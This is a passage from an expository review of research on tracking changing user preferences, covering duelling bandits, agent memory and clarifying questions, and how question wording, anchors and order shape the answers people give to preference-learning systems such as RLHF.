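To test the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Son and colleagues built datasets in which preferences change. In one, the answers to survey questions move gradually from those typical of the US to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In another, one reward model supplies the choices up to a certain date and a different one supplies them afterwards. On the survey data, the model trained with the discounted version ranked the currently preferred response higher over 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When the switch between reward models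 came late and reversed most of the choices, the gap was as much as 20%. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made little difference.

These results are good evidence that discounting helps if old choices are out of date, but weaker evidence that a designer could choose a suitable discount. On one dataset, where the choices switch from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which nobody would know for real users. In a simpler simulation, though, the final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, so a rough guess may be good enough. These datasets were also built so that every change was drift. In a real dataset, a discount would treat the arrival of new raters as a change of taste.

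### Measuring how far behind a system is

Son and colleagues' model learns from a fixed dataset, but an assistant in use chooses which options its user compares. The standard mathematical model of this situation is called duelling bandits, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each of T rounds, a system picks two of K options, shows them to the user and records which one the user prefers. A search engine does something similar when it mixes two rankings into one page and counts the clicks on results from each.

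The user's tastes in a given round form a preference matrix, a table of the probability that each option beats each of the others. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option at least half the time. Regret is how much worse the system's choices were than the winner. In each round, it is the winner's average chance of beating the two options shown, minus 50%.

For example, suppose a reader prefers long versions to short ones 70% of the time. Showing two long versions has zero regret, two short versions 0.2, and one of each 0.1. Only the mixed pair can show which length the reader prefers, so the system has to accept some regret to learn.

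Static regret compares a system with the best single option over the whole period, so it can miss a failure to keep up with changing preferences. Dynamic regret compares the system with the best option in each round. *ANACONDA* (2022) illustrates the difference with one option that is best for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half. In the digest, suppose long items win 70% of the time for 50 days and then only 30% of the time for 50 days. An assistant that sends long items throughout has a static regret of zero, since sending short ones throughout would have been no better. Its dynamic regret is 50 × 0.2 = 10, all from the second half, when it should have switched to short items.

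Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, gave what they describe as the first efficient algorithms for keeping dynamic regret low. They measure change by S, the number of times the preference matrix changes, and V, the total size of those changes. If the rate of choosing "longer" falls from 70% to 30% overnight, S is 1 and V is 0.4. If it falls by one percentage point a day for 40 days, S is 40 and V is still 0.4.

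If the algorithm is given S, its regret grows in proportion to √(S × K × T), ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can do substantially better. Because T is under a square root, regret per round falls over time, provided changes remain rare. If the algorithm isn't given S, the guarantee worsens to S × √(K × T), which is three times as large when there are nine changes.

The algorithm keeps a weight for every option and raises the weights of the ones that win. After each round, it also gives every option a small share of the total weight. An option that has lost for months therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly if the user starts to like it.

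Counting every change is too pessimistic, since most changes don't matter much. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) count a shift as significant only when every option has built up substantial regret over some stretch of time. They ask whether an algorithm can keep regret low when significant shifts are rare, without knowing in advance how many there will be.

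In general, the answer is no. Their proof uses three options, say short, medium and long items. Each day a coin toss decides the reader's mood. In one mood the reader always picks short over long, and in the other always long over short. Medium is nearly tied with both in either mood, so sending medium items every day would cause almost no regret. But over many days every comparison comes out at 50/50, so the assistant can't discover that medium is the safe choice. The data would look the same if short were the safe choice. Whatever the algorithm does, in at least one such case its regret stays at one eighth per round or more, however long it runs. This is an extreme version of the example of the tea drinker whose assistant doesn't record sleepiness.

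The answer is yes if the user's tastes are orderly enough. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins and at most their sum. Any user who fits the Bradley-Terry model meets these conditions. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm drops options that have built up too much regret, but it also starts new runs at random times, which give the dropped options another trial. In both papers, the system keeps using some rounds to test options it currently rates as worse, because otherwise it may never detect that one of them has become the best.

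### Separating a shift from a passing interest

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to update a model only on interactions that show a real change. Each user has an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared language model. When new texts by the user arrive, the system scores each one:

score = (log p_base − log p_adapted) + log p_base

Here p_base is the probability that the shared model gives to the text, and p_adapted is the probability with the user's adapter switched on. (Kim and Kim average the logarithms over the words so that long texts aren't at a disadvantage.) The part in brackets measures novelty, which is high when the adapter makes the text harder to predict. The last term measures quality and is meant to screen out gibberish, which no model predicts well. The system trains the adapter on the top 30% of texts. It also keeps up to 50 texts that the adapter still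 predicts badly, and consults relevant ones when it writes.

Suppose log p_base is −2 for an ordinary review. If log p_adapted is −1.5, the adapter already captures this side of the user, and the score is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. If log p_adapted is −2.5, the review is new, and the score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A garbled review with a log p_base of −6 and a log p_adapted of −6.5 is just as new but scores −5.5. If the user spends a week reviewing baby clothes for a friend's present, those reviews are new and well written, so they also score about −1.5. The score filters out junk reasonably well, but it can't separate a lasting shift from a passing one, because that depends on what the user does later. Kim and Kim acknowledge that abrupt changes of topic can cause this kind of "false drift".

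The study has the advantage of using real histories. The researchers put the texts of 100 people who had written scientific abstracts and 100 who had written Amazon reviews in order, then divided each person's texts into five periods. Depending on the feature, abstracts changed 1.9 to 7.1 times as much between the first and last periods as between random splits of the same person's writing, and reviews changed 2.2 to 4.3 times as much. Some of this change is probably not preference drift. A scientist who moves from studying proteins to studying galaxies will use different words even if their taste in writing stays the same, and Kim and Kim don't assume that every difference is a change in preferences.

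The system then had to write new texts as the user would. ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the output shares with the real text, gave these results for adapters trained on different selections:

| Texts used for each update | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |

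Choosing texts by score helped for abstracts, although a random 30% achieved half of the same gain over using everything. For reviews, the score made almost no difference. A simpler method that trained on all of the current period's texts and nothing older scored 0.319 on abstracts and 0.307 on reviews, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out old data. The full system reached 0.350 and 0.326, mostly because it consulted the stored texts while writing.

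*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews and gradually adjusts its estimate of the user's preferences in response to feedback, without trying to classify changes. It represents each user by weights, adding up to 100%, on ten themes such as fragrance or packaging. After each summary the user gives a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above the user's recent average, the system raises the weights of the themes that the summary emphasised, and if it is below, the system lowers them.

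For example, a user with weights of 50% on fragrance and 50% on packaging might read a summary that is 80% about fragrance and 20% about packaging, and score it 0.3 above their average. With a learning rate of 1, the system multiplies the fragrance weight by exp(0.3 × 0.8) = 1.27 and the packaging weight by exp(0.3 × 0.2) = 1.06. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the new weights are about 54% and 46%. One unusual score changes the weights only slightly, but after several rounds they reflect a lasting change in the user's preferences.

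Roy and colleagues tested this with real reviews of beauty products from a large Amazon dataset and simulated user preferences. When a simulated user's interest moved steadily from one theme to another, the estimate followed with a lag. It recovered better in a version that chose review sentences partly at random than in one that always chose the sentences that looked best. The researchers suggest that randomness reduces lock-in, where a system keeps serving the preferences it learned first and so never collects evidence against them, an explanation that fits the theory of duelling bandits.

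The system may still adapt more slowly when a user's preferences change after 500 summaries than after 50, because its learning rate and randomness both decrease over time. The study also had 61 real people compare summaries, and they preferred the personalised ones in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. But they judged summaries written for given scenarios, so these comparisons didn't test whether the system could follow a change in preferences.

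### When a question is worth asking

The assistant can ask the user instead of waiting for evidence. The expected value of a question is how much better the assistant expects to do with the answer than without it. The assistant should ask if this value outweighs the burden on the user, which includes the time, the interruption and the effort of thinking about the question.

Suppose sending the right length is worth 1 to the reader and the wrong length is worth 0, and the assistant is 70% sure that the reader wants long items today. If it sends long items without asking, the expected value is 0.7. If it asks and the reader always answers correctly, the value is 1, so asking adds 0.3. If being asked reduces the value to the reader by 0.2, asking is still worthwhile. If the assistant were already 95% sure, asking would add only 0.05, so it shouldn't ask.

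Unreliable answers make questions less valuable, and sometimes worthless. Suppose the reader's answer is right only 70% of the time. If the assistant is 70% sure of "long" and hears "short", its confidence in "long" falls to 50%, which gives it no reason to prefer short items. The question is worth nothing because neither answer would improve the assistant's choice. If the assistant had started at 60%, the same question would have been worth 0.1.

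The assistant should ask more often than this suggests, for two reasons. First, an answer about length may improve the next 50 issues as well as today's, so questions are most valuable early on. Second, if tastes can change, the assistant should become less sure as time passes. Otherwise, once confident, it would never ask again. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the reader's preference flips. An assistant that is 95% sure today should be only about 80% sure after three weeks without feedback. At that point a question is worth 0.2 again, even counting only the benefit to that day's issue, so the assistant should ask.

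### Asking first and accepting corrections afterwards

Liang and colleagues tested what happens to such an assistant. Their framework, PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), which they published from Meta in February 2026, has a loop of three steps:

1. The agent searches its notes on the user. If the instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a pre-action question, such as "Which drink do you prefer?", and saves the answer.
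2. It acts on the instruction, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user gives a post-action correction, and the agent revises its notes.

When the agent receives feedback, it looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, a language model merges them into a new version that replaces the old note. Otherwise, the agent adds a separate note. A note can therefore change completely after one remark, which makes updating very fast, but the note doesn't record how often the user said the opposite. If a reader had a steady 70% preference for long items and the agent overwrote its note after every answer, the note would be wrong 30% of the time.

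Liang and colleagues prove that each kind of feedback fixes a different problem. Their first proposition covers an agent whose notes seem to settle every task while the user's preferences change at least once. If the agent never uses corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In the proof, the user's preferred action changes at a random time. The agent sees the same instructions no matter when the change happens, so it can't know when to change its behaviour. Even its best guess leads to about T/4 mistakes, or 25 in 100 rounds. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one mistake per change.

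The second proposition covers a user whose preferences stay fixed but whose instructions are often ambiguous. Without questions, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of ambiguous rounds. If the agent can ask k questions in each ambiguous round, and the m possible answers to each question divide up the possibilities evenly, the chance of a mistake in that round is at most 1/mᵏ. Over 40 ambiguous rounds, the agent makes at most 10 mistakes on average with one four-way question per round, and at most 2.5 with two. A theorem combines the results and bounds the mistakes of an agent that uses both kinds of feedback on the order of the number of switches plus 1/mᵏ times the number of ambiguous rounds.

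The proofs assume that users answer truthfully and that a correction reveals the right action. The first proof also assumes that the agent asks only when its notes leave it unsure. It therefore shows that an agent can't rely on feeling unsure to detect a change, but it doesn't rule out asking occasionally even when the agent is sure. An agent that knew a switch was coming would have good reason to ask by the middle of the 100 rounds.

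The experiments had four phases. In phase 1, agents started without any notes and learned from simulated users. Phase 2 tested them on new tasks without feedback. Phase 3 repeated the tasks from phase 1, but the users' preferences had changed, and the agents could learn from feedback again. Phase 4 was another test without feedback.

Liang and colleagues ran this in two settings. In the "embodied" one, a simulated robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users, with 30 tasks per user in each phase. The users' preferences had exceptions. Alex, for example, liked black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy, and after the change wanted an energy drink when drowsy. In the shopping setting, the agent chose one of three products or none for 20 users, with 45 tasks each per phase, and a single unacceptable feature made a product wrong. The agents could ask at most one question per task. These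 are the success rates in the two test phases:

| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the score of the agent that could only ask beforehand fell from 54.1% to 35.7% after the change, which was worse than having no memory. Once the agent had written a note such as "Avery's preferred drink is herbal tea", it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking, so it kept bringing tea to someone who now wanted coffee. The drop appeared again with a different model for the agent or for the simulated user, and with a different memory system.

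Although it had learned nothing, the agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, probably because the new preferences were closer to what a language model would guess (such as an energy drink for a drowsy person). That makes the agent with outdated notes look worse by comparison, but it doesn't explain why that agent's own score fell by 18 points.

In shopping, the agent that only asked questions improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Each user had preferences about several features of ten kinds of product, and the agent could ask about only one thing at a time, so it may have kept asking because its notes still had gaps. Overconfidence seems to be most harmful when a note looks complete.

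In the robot tasks, the agent with both kinds of feedback scored 68.8% after the change and the agent with only corrections scored 68.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Asking questions mainly reduced the mistakes the agent made while learning, which matters if a mistake is an unwanted purchase.

The main limit of these results is that the users were simulated. In the learning phases they corrected the agent's mistakes and usually said plainly that they had changed their minds. Real users often do neither. If a user corrected one mistake in ten, an agent that relied on corrections would make about ten mistakes after each change of mind before learning of it. Being asked also couldn't change the simulated users' preferences, so the experiment can't show whether repeated questions alter what people want.

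### How people want to be asked

Liang and colleagues allowed only one question per task because questions burden users, but they didn't measure how much. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied how real people react to being asked. They built Ditto, a system that generates small apps, such as a trip planner, and places questions and alternatives inside them. Ditto might mark a value it has assumed, offer a different layout or stop to ask something before continuing. Twelve people each used it for three tasks in a session of about two hours.

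Ditto showed 330 of these prompts, and people acted on 139 (42%). They responded to 24% of prompts the first time they appeared, and 13–15% of the time when a skipped prompt appeared again. Repetition may not have caused the drop, because only prompts that people had already skipped were shown again. Participants' comments suggest that timing mattered more than number, and one person asked for "better questions, not more questions". Participants disliked being asked the same question just as insistently near the end, but some welcomed a new one about an edit they had just made.

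Ignoring a prompt also didn't mean people resented it. On a five-point scale of how welcome the prompts were, people rated the ones they had ignored 3.97 and the ones they had acted on 3.98. Some people looked at an alternative and decided they preferred what they had. An assistant that takes silence to mean annoyance or no opinion would misread these users.

Kim and colleagues conclude that reactions to being asked depend more on the person than on the task. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the prompts felt, and differences between tasks for 4%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because with 12 people and three tasks, chance alone would produce about 31% and 6%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Better evidence is that people who were receptive to prompts in their first two tasks tended to be receptive in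 the third (a correlation of 0.69).

Three of the twelve then used Ditto for their own projects over three to four days, in six or seven sessions each. From the fourth session onwards, Ditto adapted its prompts to a profile of how each person liked to be asked, including how often, how noticeably and how insistently. Parts of each profile settled by the second session. A person's own history helped predict how they would feel about a prompt, but it was hardly better than everyone's combined history for predicting whether they would respond. All three wanted a single profile that they could adjust with sliders, rather than a separate one for each task. One wanted more questions when doing research and fewer when happy to let the system decide. Three people are too few to show how common any of this is, and a few days is too short to show whether they would tire of the questions.

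Participants in the twelve-person study also said that 63% of the preferences they rated had come from seeing the prompt and had not already been on their minds.

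## How the question shapes the answer

When a Ditto user said a preference had come from seeing the prompt, the prompt may have reminded them of something they already wanted, or it may have helped them form a new preference. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, partly from cues in the question. A reader who has never thought about background in news stories might hear "Would you like more background?", remember a confusing story from last week and say yes. "Are these stories too cluttered?" might remind the same reader of a different story and lead them to ask for less. In the equation for the reader's report, Q changes the answer while L stays the same or hasn't formed yet.

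Someone who constructs a preference isn't lying, since they have no other view to hide. Construction also differs from noise, because a cue tends to push people's answers in a predictable direction. In principle, an assistant could tell the possibilities apart by changing one thing at a time:

| What is behind the answer | Same question again | Equivalent question in other words | Different consequences for the user |
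|---|---|---|---|
| A settled preference, honestly reported | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Noise | Varies without a pattern | Varies without a pattern | Varies without a pattern |
| A constructed preference | Usually the same answer, if the cues are the same | Shifts in a predictable direction | Little change |
| An attempt to steer the system | Same answer | Same answer | Changes |

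Repeating a question, the usual check for noise, can't separate a settled preference from a constructed one.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If someone would rather play bet A than bet B, standard economic theory implies they should also put a higher price on A. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets that had about the same average gain. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

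In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) contradicted that choice by putting a higher price on the long shot. Only 17% ever chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and they felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted.

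Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people do the two tasks differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, but not far enough, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. A choice has no such starting point, and people can compare the two bets' odds directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher, but the difference in prizes had no effect on choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

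Could the reversals be noise? Suppose that people truly prefer the safe bet in a share p of cases, and that they make slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The four possible combinations of answers then have to satisfy

p × (1 − p) = (a × d − b × c) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, people chose the safe bet and priced it higher in 8.5% of cases (a), and chose the long shot and priced it higher in 45.9% (d). They chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% (b), and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in 3.1% (c). The right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p × (1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value at p = 0.5, so no error rates fit these figures. At p = 0.5, noise would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but here one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

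Dishonest pricing doesn't explain the reversals either. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. After a student named a price, a roulette wheel produced an offer, and the researchers bought the bet at the offered price if it was at least as high as the student's. A false price could only make the student miss a good sale or accept a bad one. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. When the researchers challenged 11 of the students about their answers, six soon changed some of their answers. Three did so only after hearing how someone could take points from them indefinitely by trading the two bets in a circle, and two never did. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

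A shopping assistant may therefore infer one ranking of two laptops by asking how much a user would pay for each, and the opposite ranking by asking which the user would rather have. A similar effect may partly explain why Kirk and colleagues' participants often rated one AI model highest and ranked another first, although ties and carelessness would also produce mismatches.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

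A number mentioned in a question, which psychologists call an anchor, can also influence the answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. They asked whether each student would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of the student's social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Some of them would have to buy a product based on their answers, under rules that made it in their interest to answer truthfully.

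The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with higher digits offered more for all six. The 20% of students with the lowest digits would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the highest would pay $56. For the cheaper of two wines, the averages were $9 and $28.

The order of the prices was much more sensible than their level. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the other one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they are first asked whether they would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, they could reasonably say yes or no, so their answer is partly arbitrary. But their later answers have to be consistent with it, so someone who says yes must then value the rare bottle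 at more than $25.

People might depend on cues less when they know exactly what they are valuing. Researchers tested this by playing 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone through headphones. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked another group the same about 50 cents, and gave a third group no number. Everyone then named the payment they would require to hear tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. They heard the tone whenever a randomly drawn price exceeded their own. On average, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents, the 10-cent group for 40 and the group without a number for 44. The gap didn't shrink as people became more familiar with the tone.

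Later attempts to reproduce these effects have had mixed results, and in at least one large sample a random price had no effect on how much people wanted for a bottle of wine. Some apparent failures may be misreadings. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one replication reported as a failure was entirely consistent with the original results. The size of the effect for a given product is therefore hard to predict, and the threefold difference for keyboards comes from a very small class.

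A shopping agent's first question can set the user's budget. If the agent asks "Would you spend $80 on headphones?" and the user agrees, the user may then accept $60 for a basic pair and $120 for a better one. These answers are consistent with each other and with a stable preference, but the user might have given equally consistent answers at about half those prices if the agent had started at $40.

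### Which question comes first

The order of questions can matter even if their wording stays the same. In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half heard Clinton's name first and half heard Gore's. Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023), in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, give the results:

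| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, chance would rarely produce shifts of 7 and 8 points. People may have used their answer about the first man as a standard for judging the second. As *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* explains, survey researchers call it an assimilation effect when answers move closer together, as they did here, and a contrast effect when they move apart.

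The order of questions doesn't always affect the answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, swapped the order of two questions about political solidarity, one on Germany and one on Europe, in an online panel of 874 people and found no effect. An assistant that asks about several topics can randomise their order and check whether the answers differ, which takes little effort and doesn't require a theory of when order matters.

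### A prediction beside the rating box

Recommender systems often supply an anchor by showing a predicted rating next to the place where the user enters their own.

In one experiment in *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003), people rated films again while the system displayed predictions, some of which the researchers had altered. People tended to rate towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. They could also tell when a system manipulated its predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, concluded in innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that lies can gain some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term.

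Someone rating a film they saw three years ago may reasonably treat the prediction as a reminder of how good it was. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments in which people rated things just after consuming them, when memory should be less of a problem. The first two used television programmes. People's ratings still moved towards the prediction they were shown. The effect was continuous and linear, so a prediction twice as far off moved the rating about twice as far.

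Suppose the pull is 30% of the distance between the prediction and the rating a user would have given without it (a figure chosen only for illustration). A user who would have given a film 3 stars sees a prediction of 4:

reported rating = 3 + 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 3.3

The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the logged error was 0.7, so the system looks more accurate than it is. If it uses the 3.3 rating to recommend films to other people, part of the error carries over into those recommendations.

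A linear pull is easy to undo if the designer knows its strength. Here, (3.3 − 0.3 × 4) / 0.7 gives back the original 3 stars. A company could estimate the strength by hiding the prediction from a random group of users, but it might as well hide it from everyone until they have rated, so that no correction is needed. Changing the display helps less. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of the prediction biased ratings less than numbers did, but none of the displays they tried removed the bias. The bias seems to arise partly because the prediction and the user's rating use the same scale, which makes the number on the screen easy to copy.

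### Rewording the question to suit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately used effects like these, which designers usually treat as a problem. An algorithm that learns from choices has to assume something about how people make them. When the assumption is wrong, researchers normally look for a better one, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that the existing assumption would be right.

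The participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. It lost 1 point for every move, gained 1 for every coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. After learning these rules, they compared pairs of short paths. The most common assumption in RLHF is that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the total points it collects. Another is that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning it gives up fewer points compared with the best possible play.

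Suppose one path drives three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin, and another drives three squares towards it. The first scores −3 + 1 = −2 and the second scores −3, so the first has the higher partial return. But the vehicle on the first path now needs six more moves than the other to finish. Counting the coin, the detour has a regret of 5 points, and the direct path has a regret of zero. Under the logistic formula from Bradley-Terry, a person who chooses by partial return picks the detour 73% of the time, and one who chooses by regret picks the direct path more than 99% of the time. An algorithm that wrongly assumed the second person was choosing by partial return would conclude from those choices that the person dislikes coins, or likes the part of the map that the direct path crosses.

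The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside the path, without telling people to use that number. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two and choose accordingly. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to go by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to go by regret.

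| Intervention | People in each group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, then choices in a different game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | Slight, not statistically significant |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control groups were also already choosing more in line with regret, which left less room to move people in that direction.

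Nine people per group is very few. A further experiment shows how hard it is to word a question so that it has the intended effect. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge a path by the points it collected and the position it reached. The shift in that direction wasn't statistically significant, but the question did move people significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended.

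### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

The interventions changed how people used the points' values to make a choice. The values themselves stayed the same, because everyone had learned the same rules. One can see the new question as a better measuring instrument, since "prefer" is vague and "better immediate outcomes" specifies what to compare. One can also see it as a way of getting people to agree with the algorithm.

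The experiment can partly settle this, because the researchers knew the true rewards and could check what the algorithm learned against them. On the original grid, both reworded questions led more often to rewards that produced near-optimal driving, which is an improvement in measurement. Training people to go by partial return made their choices fit the assumed model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what choices based on partial return can reveal.

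With a real user, a designer doesn't know the true rewards and can observe only how well the model fits the user's answers. Suppose the news assistant replaces "Which version do you prefer?" with "Which version did you enjoy more just now?" The answers may become more consistent and easier to predict, but they may no longer reflect the reader's wish to be well informed at work, which the old question allowed the reader to consider. A better fit is evidence of better measurement only if the answers also predict something the question didn't mention, such as whether the reader still values the digest a month later.

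Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining answers to several kinds of question. In their example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. A system needs information about both outcomes and decisions, and no single wording of a question provides both.

### An interview about a social media feed

The same doubt applies to questions that help people work out what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people who design their own feed leave out a lot. They write "funny posts" or "important news" and discover what is missing only when they see the result.

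In the study, 400 people first described a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. The other half wrote a second description themselves, with written advice to consider the same things. A system built a feed from each description by selecting and ranking real posts from Bluesky, a social network. Each person rated 20 posts from each of their two feeds and said which feed they preferred.

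| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions. The written advice made no reliable difference, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. People who preferred their first feed often found the interview feed repetitive, or complained that it strayed from the main subject to cover all their smaller wishes.

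Some of the questions clearly uncovered facts that the person already knew, rather than creating a preference. When one participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community", the interviewer asked where that was, and the participant said northeast Ohio. The interviewer asked another participant, who had requested news of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners, whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some fan excitement. The participant answered "factual", marked it as essential, and later disliked the first feed for containing "a lot of opinions". Opinions in sports news may have long irritated this participant, or factual reporting may have become a requirement when the interviewer offered it as one of two options.

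The interviews may have changed people's standards as well as uncovering their wishes. People who had been interviewed rated the posts in both feeds lower, including the posts chosen from the description they had written beforehand. People who received written advice instead had 1.36 times the odds of giving such a post a higher rating. Popowski and colleagues suggest that spelling out what they wanted made people more exacting. If so, part of the interview feed's advantage may come from meeting standards that the interview had raised.

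To separate the two, researchers could ask people to rate a set of posts before the interview, then check whether the interview's description predicts those ratings better than the person's own description does. If it does, the interview uncovered a preference that already existed. If it doesn't, the interview may still have helped the user, but the assistant would be wrong to record the answer as a taste the user had always had. This test would not show whether such effects outlast the conversation.

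### The argument that feedback may contain no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn findings like these into an argument about RLHF in general. It has four steps:

1. RLHF treats each answer as the report of a preference that the person already has and that the task captures.
2. People often answer without any such preference. They may have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, they may construct one from the cues, or they may understand the question in their own way.
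3. These failures are common in judgements about values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral, which matter most for alignment.
4. Combining answers, however cleverly, can't recover a preference that they never contained. Researchers should therefore check what the answers measure before they work on aggregating them.

Decades of research support the second step. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Framing effects are further evidence. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

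To support the third step, Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

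Such cases are not typical. In PluriHarms, people rated pairs of equivalent requests within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as having no preference behind them ("non-attitudes"), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the results don't show that 57% of all feedback has no preference behind it. The classification also depends on judgement. If the greeting appeared beside better or worse replies on different days, the person may have been rating it by comparison, and a score of 10 would then reflect a preference.

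Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A designer who filters for consistency will therefore get a stricter model. That may be because careful people notice more harm. But someone who gives nearly everything 95 is also bound to be consistent, since the scale leaves little room above, while someone who makes finer distinctions in the middle can vary in both directions. The results therefore don't show whether filtering brings the ratings closer to what people think, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether it improves the resulting reward models.

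A third problem is that people may interpret the same word differently, which consistency checks cannot detect. One person may understand "helpful" as informative, another as comforting. Even if each applies their own meaning consistently, the system will record their different definitions as different values. To detect this, researchers have to ask people what they took the question to mean, or compare how groups respond to many related items.

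### Is a 75% choice a preference?

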